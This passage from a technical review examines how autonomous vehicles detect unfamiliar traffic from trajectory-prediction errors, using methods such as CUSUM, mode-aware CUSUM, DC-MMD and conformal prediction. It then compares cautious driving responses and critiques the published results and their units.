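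$$W_t=\max_{1\le k\le t+1}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t}\ell_i$$

Choosing $k=t+1$ means that nothing has changed yet, and the sum is then zero. Every other choice includes $\ell_t$, and the largest sum up to the previous step is $W_{t-1}$. The formula therefore reduces to

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell_t),\qquad W_0=0$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. It has to store only one number. Without the zero in the formula, an hour of normal driving would build up a large negative total, which new evidence would have to cancel first.

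The perturbed NGSIM tracks described earlier raised the mean error of the predictor GRIP++ from 0.73 m to 1.82 m. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around each mean, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 m. The ratio is then

$$\ell_t=\frac{1.82-0.73}{0.5^2}\left(e_t-\frac{0.73+1.82}{2}\right)=4.36\,(e_t-1.275)$$

A typical error after the change adds 2.4, and a typical error before it subtracts 2.4. With a threshold of 6.9, three typical errors after the change are enough, since they add up to 7.1. Real errors vary, as in this invented sequence, where the change comes at step 4:

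| Step | Error | Evidence added | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 m | −2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 m | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 m | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 m | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 m | −0.3 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 1.9 m | 2.7 | 7.4 (alarm) |

The large error at step 2 has no lasting effect because the next error cancels it. After the change, one smaller error hardly delays the alarm. The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 1 m, a typical error after the change would add only 0.6, and the alarm would take about 12 steps instead of three.

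### Converting a false-alarm budget into a threshold

A threshold of $b=\ln\gamma$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$ steps, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of change detection. The threshold of 6.9 corresponds to 1,000 steps, but the actual mean in the example would be roughly 5,000 steps.

The delay after a change is approximately

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(g\,\|\,f)},\qquad D(g\,\|\,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\ln\frac{g(e)}{f(e)}\right]$$

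where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per step after the change (2.4 in the example). Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other rule has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful errors before the change. For CUSUM, that means starting from $W=0$.

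Each threshold in the table allows a tenth of the corresponding break-even false-alarm rate from the section on scoring. The calculation assumes ten prediction errors per second from one target car.

| Response | False-alarm budget | Steps between false alarms | Threshold | Steps to alarm after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer gap | 5.8 an hour | 6,200 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Driving 30 km/h slower | One every 7 hours | 257,000 | 12.5 | 5.2 |
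| Stopping on the motorway | One every 290 hours | 10.4 million | 16.2 | 6.8 |

Making false alarms about 1,700 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only three steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$. If the monitor runs a separate sum for each of eight neighbours, each sum may raise false alarms at only an eighth of the total allowed rate. This adds $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ to the threshold and about one step to the delay.

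These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the developer knows both distributions. Neither is true of real traffic.

### When the errors after a change are unknown

A developer can estimate $f$ from ordinary traffic, but $g$ depends on a scene nobody has foreseen. Guo and colleagues found that errors before and after a change each fit a mixture of two bell curves. To test how much not knowing $g$ matters, they compared three versions of CUSUM given different amounts of information. The results below are for the ADE of GRIP++ on ApolloScape, a dataset of dense city traffic in Beijing, with every detector set to the same mean time to false alarm.

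| Model of errors before the change | Model of errors after the change | Average evidence per step after the change | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves | Two bell curves | 1.98 | 3 steps |
| Two bell curves | One bell curve | 0.95 | 5 steps |
| One bell curve | One bell curve | 0.54 | 8 steps |

A detector that compared each error with a recent moving average took 15 steps to detect a change, while a chi-square test took 50. The moving-average detector is poorly suited to lasting changes because its average soon adjusts to the new errors.

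If the developer uses a guess $\hat g$ instead of the true distribution, the average evidence per step after the change becomes

$$D(g\,\|\,f)-D(g\,\|\,\hat g)$$

The rule still works if $\hat g$ is closer to the truth than $f$ is. For a second predictor, FQA, Guo and colleagues report 0.203 for the first term and 0.041 for the second, but elsewhere they give 1.01 for the first term with the same predictor, dataset and error measure. With a threshold of 7 and a perfect guess, first-term values of 0.203 and 1.01 would imply delays of about 35 and 7 steps, so the published delays are uncertain.

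For a completely unknown change, they assume that the whole distribution of errors moves up by at least $\kappa$ and use $\ln[f(e_t-\kappa)/f(e_t)]$ as the evidence. With a single bell curve and a true shift of $\eta$, the average evidence per step is

$$\frac{\kappa\,(2\eta-\kappa)}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice the true shift. In the running example the true shift is 1.09 m. Assuming 0.5 m gives 1.7 per step, while assuming 2.5 m gives −1.6, and the monitor would probably never raise an alarm. The same thing happened in a test by Guo and colleagues with a true shift of 2.5, in which an assumed shift of 1 worked but 5 and 10 failed. A developer should therefore set $\kappa$ to the smallest increase in error worth detecting.

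### Low-error and high-error modes

Prediction errors also rise and fall in familiar traffic. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes two modes: a low-error mode, when traffic moves steadily, and a high-error mode, when drivers interact in ways that are harder to predict, such as when they merge or change lanes. An ordinary CUSUM treats each error as an independent draw from the overall distribution, so a long spell in the high-error mode can trigger a false alarm.

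Highway traffic tends to switch modes less often than city traffic. A car following another at constant speed may stay in the low-error mode for a long time, until another vehicle cuts in or a wave of braking reaches it. At a city intersection, cars turn, yield and meet pedestrians within a few seconds, and each interaction can change how predictable the cars are.

The published numbers give this only weak support. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* states in its text that the chance of switching modes is about 5% per step on highways and 50% to 90% in cities. Its table gives 15% for highway car-following and 32% for stop-and-go traffic, but the caption defines these figures as the chance of staying in the same mode, which would reverse the comparison. If the figures are switching rates, a mode lasts 20 steps on average at 5% and just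 over one step at 90%. The share of high-error driving is just as uncertain. Guo and Su reported 51.6% for GRIP++ on NGSIM in the first version of their paper and 5.9% in a later one.

Their detector, mode-aware CUSUM, keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. At every step it does the following:

1. Assign the new error to the mode that makes it most probable, taking into account how common each mode is.
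2. Adjust that mode's threshold to the spread of recent errors.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood ratio using that mode's distribution as $f$.
4. Add the ratio to that mode's sum, and raise an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold.

Halving the spread of recent errors quadruples the unsmoothed threshold. The first step can make novel scenes harder to detect. If a new road layout produces errors about as large as those in a busy merge, the detector assigns them to the high-error mode, where errors of that size are normal, so they add little evidence.

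In simulations with several switching patterns, the benefit of tracking modes depended on the pattern. The average delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps when the chance of a switch depended only on the current mode, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps when the mode never changed. Guo and Su say that a constant mode may represent a highway in light traffic, so highway monitors may gain little from tracking modes.

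The detector's main results also depend on the developer knowing the distribution of errors after the change. In another test, lacking that knowledge raised the detection delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.895.

### How DC-MMD works

DC-MMD, short for data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy, does not need a model of the errors after a change. It asks whether recent errors still resemble those from familiar traffic, using the maximum mean discrepancy that De Candido used to compare highD with NGSIM. The version for trajectory prediction, published in March 2026, works as follows:

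1. Pair each error with the one before it, giving $(e_{t-1},e_t)$.
2. Collect errors in blocks of 50, which gives 49 pairs per block.
3. Calculate the discrepancy $D_j$ between the pairs in block $j$ and pairs from familiar traffic.
4. Subtract an offset $\zeta$ and add the result to a running sum, $W_j=\max(0,\,W_{j-1}+D_j-\zeta)$.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds the threshold, or else start a new block.

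The pairs let the detector pick up changes in the order of errors. Suppose familiar traffic produces ten small errors followed by ten large ones, and a new scene alternates between small and large errors. The two sequences have the same average and spread, but most pairs in familiar traffic contain two similar errors, while every pair in the new scene contains one small and one large error.

In an invented example, blocks of familiar traffic have a discrepancy of about 0.05, blocks from a new scene have 0.25, and the offset is 0.08. Each block from the new scene adds 0.17 to the sum, which passes a threshold of 0.5 after three blocks, or 15 s at ten errors per second. In familiar traffic, the sum stays near zero because each block subtracts 0.03 on average.

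The guarantees come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model is one in which an unseen state, such as the error mode, switches at random and determines which measurements are likely. For blocks of $m$ steps and a threshold $b$, they proved that

$$\mathrm{MTFA}\ge m\,e^{qb}$$

where $q$ is a positive constant, and that the worst-case delay grows no faster than in proportion to $mb$. As with ordinary CUSUM, false alarms become much rarer for a small increase in delay. Their method compares each block with a new block from a second sequence that is known to be free of changes. A vehicle has no such sequence, so the trajectory version uses stored data from familiar traffic instead.

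The published offset undermines the guarantee. The sum must fall on average in familiar traffic, but *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* sets the offset to 0.05, the average discrepancy of familiar blocks. The average change per block is then zero, and chance variation pushes the sum upwards over time. Doubling a large threshold would then make false alarms only about four times rarer, not exponentially rarer as in the formula. The proof would need an offset of at least 0.2 with blocks of 50, even if the stored data contained no noise. In practice, an offset somewhat above the familiar average may be enough, but the developer would have to check the false-alarm rate on recorded traffic.

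### Results on NGSIM

All the detectors in the NGSIM comparison received the same sequence of prediction errors. The single-scene scores use each error separately, while the other detectors accumulate evidence over time.

| Detector | AUROC on NGSIM |
|---|---|
| Single-scene scores (negative log-likelihood and a Gaussian mixture) | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Earlier CUSUM variants | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 |

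FPR@95 was 0.24 for DC-MMD and 0.62 for the weakest method. Across NGSIM and two city datasets, DC-MMD reduced detection delay by 15% to 35% at comparable false-alarm rates. It performed less well in dense city traffic, with an AUROC of 0.84 on ApolloScape.

Much of the improvement on NGSIM may come simply from using more than one prediction error. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and a single error gives an AUROC of 0.72, the average of six or seven independent errors would give about 0.93. The comparison did not include a plain moving average, which is worth trying before a more complicated method.

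The single-scene results are also weak evidence about methods that use the predictor's internal features, because the Gaussian mixture in this comparison received only the errors. Results for the same method also vary between papers. Mode-aware CUSUM has an AUROC of 0.88 on NGSIM in this comparison, but Guo and Su report 0.93 with GRIP++ in their own paper, assuming full knowledge of the errors after a change.

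DC-MMD has a clearer advantage when occasional errors are extremely large. In the running example, a tracking fault producing a single error of 5 m would add 16 to the CUSUM total and trigger an alarm at once. In DC-MMD, the same fault affects only two of the 49 pairs in a block, and the discrepancy has an upper limit. In experiments, replacing bell-curve errors with two distributions that produce more extreme values increased DC-MMD's delay by 17% and 18%, compared with 38% and 52% for a CUSUM that assumes a bell curve. Limiting how much one error can add to the total would give an ordinary CUSUM some of the same protection.

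All these methods need little computing. Guo and Su measured 5.1 ms per step for mode-aware CUSUM and 38.7 ms for an ensemble.

### Inconsistent units in the DC-MMD results

The delay of 17.5 steps reported for DC-MMD does not fit the published algorithm. With separate blocks of 50 steps, the algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. It would therefore take about 50 steps to detect a change at the start of a block, and the reported delay is supposed to be a worst case. In tests on a simulated power grid, Zhang and colleagues used blocks of five steps and found average delays of just over five steps for a clear change, as one would expect.

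If the delay of 17.5 is measured in blocks, it equals 875 steps, or 88 s at ten steps per second. The experiments may instead have used a sliding window that updates at every step, in which case the delay could be 17.5 steps. A footnote on computing time mentions sliding-window updates, but the guarantees are for separate blocks.

The mean time to false alarm, given as about 2, is also unclear. The value cannot be in steps, because the first alarm could come only after 50 steps. It may be a base-10 logarithm, in which case 2 would mean 100 steps, or a false alarm every 10 s. Guo and Su report false alarms as base-10 logarithms, and in a workshop version from January 2026, Guo and colleagues label the same kind of graph "Log of Mean Time to False Alarm".

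However, a base-10 logarithmic scale does not fit another experiment in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, which gives a delay of 16.7 steps at a mean time to false alarm of about 1. On that scale, a value of 1 means ten steps, and a detector that raises an alarm about every ten steps in familiar traffic should not need 17 steps to respond to a change. The ranking of the methods may still be right, since they all share the same scale, but the absolute figures are not a sound basis for setting a threshold or estimating a stopping distance.

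### Correlated errors and lasting shifts

Consecutive prediction errors are strongly dependent because the forecasts overlap. Two forecasts made 0.1 s apart, each covering 5 s, share 4.9 s of the car's actual path, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

In the running example, suppose a driver makes an ordinary lane change that the predictor misses, and the error stays at 1.82 m for 3 s. At ten errors per second, CUSUM adds about 2.4 for each of the 30 errors, or about 71 in total, far above even the threshold of 16.2 for stopping on the motorway. Because CUSUM counts one manoeuvre as 30 separate pieces of evidence, the guarantee of 290 hours between false alarms no longer applies.

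The developer could use only one error every 5 s, so that the forecasts do not overlap, but three errors would then take about 15 s to collect. Another option is to use every error and set the threshold from continuous recordings of familiar traffic rather than the formula. *Change, dependence, and discovery* explains that the theory also extends to dependent data, but the ratio then has to reflect how likely each error is given the previous ones. The hidden Markov model behind DC-MMD does this only in part, because it allows for long spells in one mode but treats errors within a mode as independent.

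This problem may not show up in the published tests. Guo and colleagues picked 2,500 test scenes at random from each dataset. If they joined unrelated scenes into one sequence, neighbouring errors would be almost independent, unlike those from a continuous drive.

The perturbations in the tests also favour CUSUM because they continued once they began. The errors therefore rose suddenly and stayed high, which is the pattern CUSUM is designed to detect. But when a car swerves around debris, the errors may be high for only two or three seconds.

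Short tracks also make detection difficult. The simulated sequences for mode-aware CUSUM lasted 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps per second, while half the vehicles in highD are in view for less than 13.6 s. A car driving alongside the ego vehicle may stay in view longer, but many others will leave before enough evidence builds up. A monitor could sum the errors from several cars, but cars in the same queue often produce large errors at the same moment, which makes the errors even more correlated.

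### The delay built into error monitoring

The ADE of a 5 s forecast is known only after 5 s, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 150 m. The published delays exclude this wait because each error is indexed by the time of the forecast, not the time when the vehicle could calculate it. On NGSIM, Guo and colleagues forecast 25 steps ahead, which is 5 s at five steps per second. If DC-MMD does need 17.5 steps, or another 3.5 s, the alarm comes 8.5 s after the change, by which time a vehicle at 30 m/s has travelled 255 m.

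In the earlier example of the stationary work vehicle, the ego vehicle had 1.9 s before it needed to begin full braking and 4.2 s before impact. A monitor using the full ADE could not finish computing the error for any prediction from that scene before the collision.

The wait is shorter if the monitor checks only the first part of each forecast. For example, the predictor might forecast that the work vehicle will accelerate from rest at 1 m/s², but the vehicle stays still.

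| Time after the forecast | Distance travelled at 30 m/s | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 90 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 s | 150 m | 12.5 m |

A position error of 0.5 m after 1 s may be normal for a car travelling at 30 m/s, but it is suspicious for a stationary vehicle, whose position should be easy to predict. The developer therefore needs separate error distributions for different speeds and times after the forecast. The monitor can then compare each new position with the forecasts made one, two and three seconds earlier, and judge each error against the usual size for that interval. In the work-vehicle example, a check after 1 s leaves 0.9 s before the vehicle has to brake. At ten errors per second, the monitor can collect nine more in that time, although their forecasts overlap heavily.

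The wait can also be shorter when a driver suddenly behaves in a new way, because forecasts made just before the change go wrong too, and the monitor can measure their growing errors as the manoeuvre unfolds. If the predictor instead starts to fail because the vehicle has entered an unfamiliar road layout, its earlier forecasts may all have been correct, so the monitor has to wait until new forecasts can be checked.

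Error monitoring is better suited to changes that last minutes or longer, such as snow, a region with different driving habits, a misaligned sensor or a faulty software update. An alarm that comes 10 s after the start of a snowy stretch is still useful for the rest of the drive. For a stopped vehicle or a wrong-way driver, the ego vehicle needs a detector that responds to the scene itself. Error monitoring can also detect a pure concept shift, which detectors that use only the inputs miss.

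## Responses that keep the vehicle driving

A detector's alarm usually indicates only that something looks unfamiliar. The alarm may be false, or the scene may be new but easy to predict. The vehicle therefore needs responses that it can use often and reverse easily. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Protects against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Simple physical forecast | A learned forecast that contradicts a car's visible motion | The driver is about to brake or turn |
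| Forecast region with a chosen coverage | Ordinary forecast errors | The scene differs from the calibration data |
| Every position a car could reach | Any manoeuvre within assumed limits | The regions fill the road |
| Longer gap | A late reaction to braking ahead | Another car fills the gap, or the danger is not ahead |
| Lower speed | Late reactions and severe impacts | The traffic behind stays fast |
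| No optional lane changes | Misjudged cars in the next lane | Staying in the lane is dangerous |
| A plan that several models accept | Disagreement between models | All the models share a mistake |
| A plan with a verified escape | A forecast that turns out wrong partway through a manoeuvre | The alarm is late, or traffic breaks the escape's assumptions |

### Simple physical forecasts

The simplest substitute forecast assumes that each car keeps its speed and follows its lane. This loses little accuracy in ordinary traffic, as the constant-velocity results on highD showed. It would correct the mistake about the stationary work vehicle at once, because it predicts that a stationary vehicle will stay where it is. It also handles a wrong-way driver at steady speed. But it ignores the reasons drivers have for changing speed, so it would predict that a car approaching a queue will drive straight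 through it. Assuming constant acceleration helps once the car has begun to brake, but the developer has to hold the predicted speed at zero once it reaches zero. Otherwise, the forecast for a car braking from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² would show it reversing at 10 m/s after 5 s.

A more elaborate substitute models drivers as planners. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) learned from recordings how much drivers value progress, smoothness and distance from other cars, then predicted the path that best satisfies those preferences. They compared this predictor with a neural network and tested several ways of switching between the two. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres.

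| Test scenes | Network only | Planning-based only | Switch on ensemble disagreement | Switch by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| New roundabout exits | 2.96 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Noisy tracks | 7.09 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.06 |

The classifier learned from the network's own training errors to recognise bad forecasts, such as paths that leave the road. The ensemble did worse because its five networks often made similar wrong forecasts. Another detector compared the forecast with what the driver did. It was always right after 30 time steps, but the forecast was only 30 steps long, so the result came too late to use. Switching after five steps gave an ADE of 0.82 m at the new exits, slightly worse than using the planning-based predictor all the time.

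These results probably overstate how well the substitute performs. Sun and colleagues gave both predictors the route each car would follow, including its exit from the roundabout. On a highway, this would be like telling the predictor which lane a driver will choose, which is much of what it has to predict. They also used basic predictors and measured only forecast error, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ego vehicle would have driven more safely.

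### Conformal prediction

A planner can also keep the forecast and leave more room around it. Conformal prediction sets the size of this region from errors on calibration scenes, which the predictor did not train on. With $K$ errors and an allowed miss rate $\delta$, the radius is the $j$th smallest error:

$$C=e_{(j)},\qquad j=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

For 99 calibration errors and 90% coverage, the error bound is the 90th smallest error. For the 685 calibration scenes and 95% coverage in Chugh and Dorn, it is the 652nd. If a new scene comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The coverage guarantee therefore holds for any error distribution and any predictor, however poor.

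The regions are large when the predictor is poor. A circle with a radius of 10 m covers two full lanes on each side of the car, so a highway planner would need separate limits along and across the road.

The guarantee holds on average over scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is novel, the region could miss the car in every novel scene and the overall coverage would hardly change. Chugh and Dorn also calibrated each time step separately. If misses at five time steps were independent, the whole path would stay inside its 95% regions only 77% of the time. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead rank each calibration run by its largest scaled error over all cars and time steps. Their guarantee covers all cars and time steps jointly, but the regions are larger.

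The ranking argument no longer holds under distribution shift. If sideways errors in familiar traffic follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, a limit of 1.64 m covers 90% of them. If the standard deviation doubles in unfamiliar roadworks, the same limit covers only 59%. The ego vehicle can also cause a shift itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a planner using conformal regions drives differently from the one that collected the calibration data, and other drivers react to the change. It proposes alternating between driving and recalibrating until the regions stop changing.

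Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the region during the drive. One simple version uses

$$C_{t+1}=C_t+s\,(m_t-\delta)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the car was outside the region and 0 if it was inside, and $s$ is a step size. With $s=1$ m and $\delta=0.1$, a miss widens the region by 0.9 m and a hit narrows it by 0.1 m. The two balance only when a tenth of forecasts miss, so average coverage returns to about 90% over a long drive, even after a shift.

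Rahaman and colleagues note that this average does not ensure safety at any particular moment, since all the misses could fall in the few seconds that matter. Like error monitoring, the method has to wait for the outcome of each forecast, so it suits lasting changes, such as an afternoon of snow, better than sudden ones, such as a stopped car.

Another option is to add a margin to the radius in advance, although nobody can know the right margin for an unforeseen scene. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that if a shift moves errors by at most some distance, adding that distance to the radius preserves the guarantee. In the roadworks example, a 1 m margin raises coverage from 59% to 81%, still short of 90% because the shift is larger than assumed.

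Rahaman and colleagues reduce the guesswork by measuring something observable, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration errors for the current conditions. In a small simulation with two moving obstacles, their robust regions kept the intended 90% coverage across ten shifted conditions, while regions calibrated on the original conditions led to collisions. Frequent replanning prevented many such collisions even when coverage was poor. The generator had trained on data from half of the ten conditions, so the test gives little evidence about conditions unlike any of them. Each planning step took up to 0.5 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m.

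### Every position a car could reach

The most cautious forecast includes every position a car could physically reach. The table assumes a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate forwards at 3 m/s² and sideways at 2 m/s².

| Time | Range of possible positions along the road | Possible movement to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.5 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 22 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 50 m | 9 m |
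| 5 s | 131 m | 25 m |

After 2 s the car could be in the next lane, and after 3 s it could be anywhere across a three-lane carriageway. In dense traffic, these possible positions soon leave the planner no free path.

Developers can shrink the regions by assuming that drivers obey the law. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, considers only legally feasible movements. But the forecast then excludes wrong-way drivers and cars crossing solid lines. A reasonable compromise is to drop the legal limits only for cars the monitor has flagged.

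### Longer gaps and lower speeds

A longer gap gives the ego vehicle time to respond when the forecast for the car ahead is wrong. If the ego vehicle travels at $v_e$, reacts after a delay $d$ and brakes at $a_e$, while the car ahead starts at $v_l$ and brakes at $a_l$, it needs a gap of

$$g=v_e d+\frac{v_e^2}{2a_e}-\frac{v_l^2}{2a_l}$$

The table assumes that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 6 m/s².

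| Ego speed | Speed of the car ahead | Delay | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 34 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 94 m |
| 25 m/s | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 58 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 2.5 s | 76 m |

A delay of 0.5 s is plausible if the ego vehicle reacts directly to measured braking. The delay could reach 2.5 s if the planner relies for two seconds on forecasts that the car ahead will soon speed up again. Those two seconds add 60 m to the required gap. Slowing the ego vehicle to 25 m/s reduces the required gap to 58 m while the car ahead travels at 30 m/s, but the required gap rises to 76 m once that car also slows to 25 m/s.

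Opening an extra 60 m also takes 12 s if the ego vehicle drives 5 m/s slower than the car ahead, so the longer gap protects against later surprises rather than the current one. At 30 m/s, 94 m is a following distance of 3.1 s, and in busy traffic another car will probably move into it. A car that cuts in halfway leaves less than 47 m. The gap is also too short if the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle at the same distance. The last term of the formula is then zero, and the ego vehicle needs 150 m at 30 m/s or 115 m at 25 m/s.

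Slowing down also helps with stationary hazards and reduces the energy of any impact, but it creates a risk of being hit from behind. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes as hard as the ego vehicle, the gap between them shrinks by 1.5 s times the drop in speed. Slowing by 5 m/s shortens the gap by 7.5 m, which leaves enough room if that driver is 30 m behind. Stopping from 30 m/s would require a gap of 45 m, so the same driver would hit the ego vehicle.

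Driving steadily below the speed of traffic also adds conflicts. Suppose a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour at 30 m/s, or about 11 per kilometre. About 200 vehicles an hour would catch up with an ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, and about 330 with one travelling 30 km/h slower than the traffic. Each would have to brake or change lanes. The planner should therefore check the gap behind, slow gradually unless the hazard is close, and limit how far it falls below the speed of the surrounding traffic. In heavy snow, when everyone slows down, these conflicts largely disappear.

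### Cancelling optional lane changes

A lane change exposes the ego vehicle to drivers in another lane, and postponing it usually only delays the vehicle. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this response on a simulated lorry on a three-lane highway. Ten networks each learned by trial and error to estimate the value of ten actions, such as braking or changing lanes to the left. The driving software ruled out any action for which the standard deviation of the ten estimates exceeded 2% of their mean. In familiar traffic, this ratio was typically about 1% for the chosen action.

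In one test, a car approached the lorry from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, although no car in training had exceeded 35 m/s. A standard version of the software changed lanes and caused a crash. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but its disagreement about that action was above 2.5%, compared with about 1.5% for slowing gently, so the lorry slowed gently and changed lanes after the car had passed. Judging each action separately let the lorry keep driving, whereas a single alarm for the whole scene might have made it brake hard.

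The other main test involved a stopped car, which was also absent from training. As soon as the car came within the 200 m sensor range, the disagreement passed the threshold and the lorry braked at 4 m/s². From 25 m/s it needed only 78 m to stop, whereas the standard version braked too late.

Hoel and colleagues showed only a few such scenes and did not count unnecessary interventions. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), found that disagreement could also be high for rare events within the training data. Lane changes in the highway simulation took 4 s and could not be aborted, so the software had to rule them out before they began. A real vehicle can sometimes return to its lane, but the planner must first check that the space is still free.

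This response fails when the vehicle has to leave its lane. The vehicle can miss an exit and take the next one, but at the end of a merging lane it has to merge or stop.

### Planning when models disagree

Instead of ruling out actions, a planner can look for one that every model finds acceptable. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models to judge how likely an expert driver would be to choose a given plan. Their planner then picked the plan with the best worst score. Some invented scores show the effect, where higher is better:

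| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 |
| Change left | −7 | −1 | −2 | −3.3 | −7 |
| Slow down in lane | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3.0 | −3 |

The average favours keeping the same speed, even though one model considers it very unlike expert driving. The worst-case rule favours slowing down.

Filos and colleagues tested the planner in a town-driving simulator, on road layouts missing from its training data. Compared with a single model, the worst-case rule raised the share of successful runs from 74% to 87% on unusual turns, from 70% to 88% on hills and from 20% to 42% at roundabouts, where most runs still failed. Using the most optimistic model's score instead gave a success rate of only 6% at roundabouts. The worst-case rule can only choose among plans that the models have scored, and it offers no protection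 if they all give the same bad plan a high score.

### Plans that keep an escape available

An escape manoeuvre is useful only if it is still possible when the alarm comes. Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a lorry and the car ahead of it brakes unexpectedly. Dropping back behind the lorry works only if the planner has kept that space in reach. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a way to ensure this:

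1. Start in a safe state with a verified escape manoeuvre.
2. Search for a plan whose first step will still leave a verified escape.
3. If there is one, drive that step and search again.
4. If there is none, carry out the escape verified in the previous step.

The planner has to predict other cars' motion only until the escape manoeuvre reaches a safe state. At the paper's braking rate of 4 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 7.5 s, and the regions other cars could reach become very large in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² shortens this to 5 s but is less comfortable. On highways, *SanDRA* can avoid the stop by ending the manoeuvre in provably safe adaptive cruise control, so the vehicle continues behind the car ahead.

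*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) connects a fallback plan to an OOD detector. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out only its first step. Here the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan with the same first step, so the fallback is still available if the alarm comes one step later. The fallback must end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe without the component that may have failed. On a highway, the fallback plan would have to rely on measured distances and speeds rather than on the learned forecasts.

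The detector and fallback were tested together on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. The camera network's training data did not include rain or snow, which could make the network fail. The system was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

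Conformal calibration limits how often the detector misses a fault. If $n$ calibration runs contain a fault, then

$$P(\text{miss})\le\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the conditions at the first fault differ between calibration and use. To keep the first two terms below 5%, the developer needs at least 20 runs with real faults. In a scene nobody foresaw, TV could be close to 1, and the formula then guarantees nothing.

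Sinha and colleagues also don't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm. A highway vehicle needs a way to return, for instance once the score has stayed well below the threshold for several seconds. Newer methods look for places to retreat during the drive. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose AI models to suggest where a robot could retreat, then plans a path that avoids known kinds of failure.

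A planner's last-resort action also needs a safety check. In simulations for *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), a baseline planner repeated its last workable control input whenever it could find no safe plan, which caused collisions. The baseline collided in 10% of runs, while the paper's own method had no collisions in 100 runs. *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies its recovery manoeuvres before using them, but if none passes, the vehicle brakes without the same check. Braking is often the best choice left, but a car close behind can make it dangerous.

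### Testing the detector and response together

A good detector can trigger a harmful response, and a good response can hide a poor detector. A developer can test them together in closed-loop simulation, where the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next:

1. Collect dangerous novel scenes, harmless novel scenes and many hours of ordinary traffic.
2. Run each scene twice from the same starting state, with and without the response.
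3. Count the crashes that the response prevents and those it causes.
4. Count interventions in runs where the vehicle would have been safe anyway.
5. Repeat the test with a perfect alarm, with random alarms of the same frequency, and with the cautious setting always on.

The last step separates the detector's contribution from the benefit of driving more cautiously. If random alarms prevent as many crashes as the detector's alarms, the detector adds nothing to that benefit.

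Here are invented results for 200 novel scenes:

| | Crash with the response | No crash with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without it | 15 | 25 |
| No crash without it | 3 | 157 |

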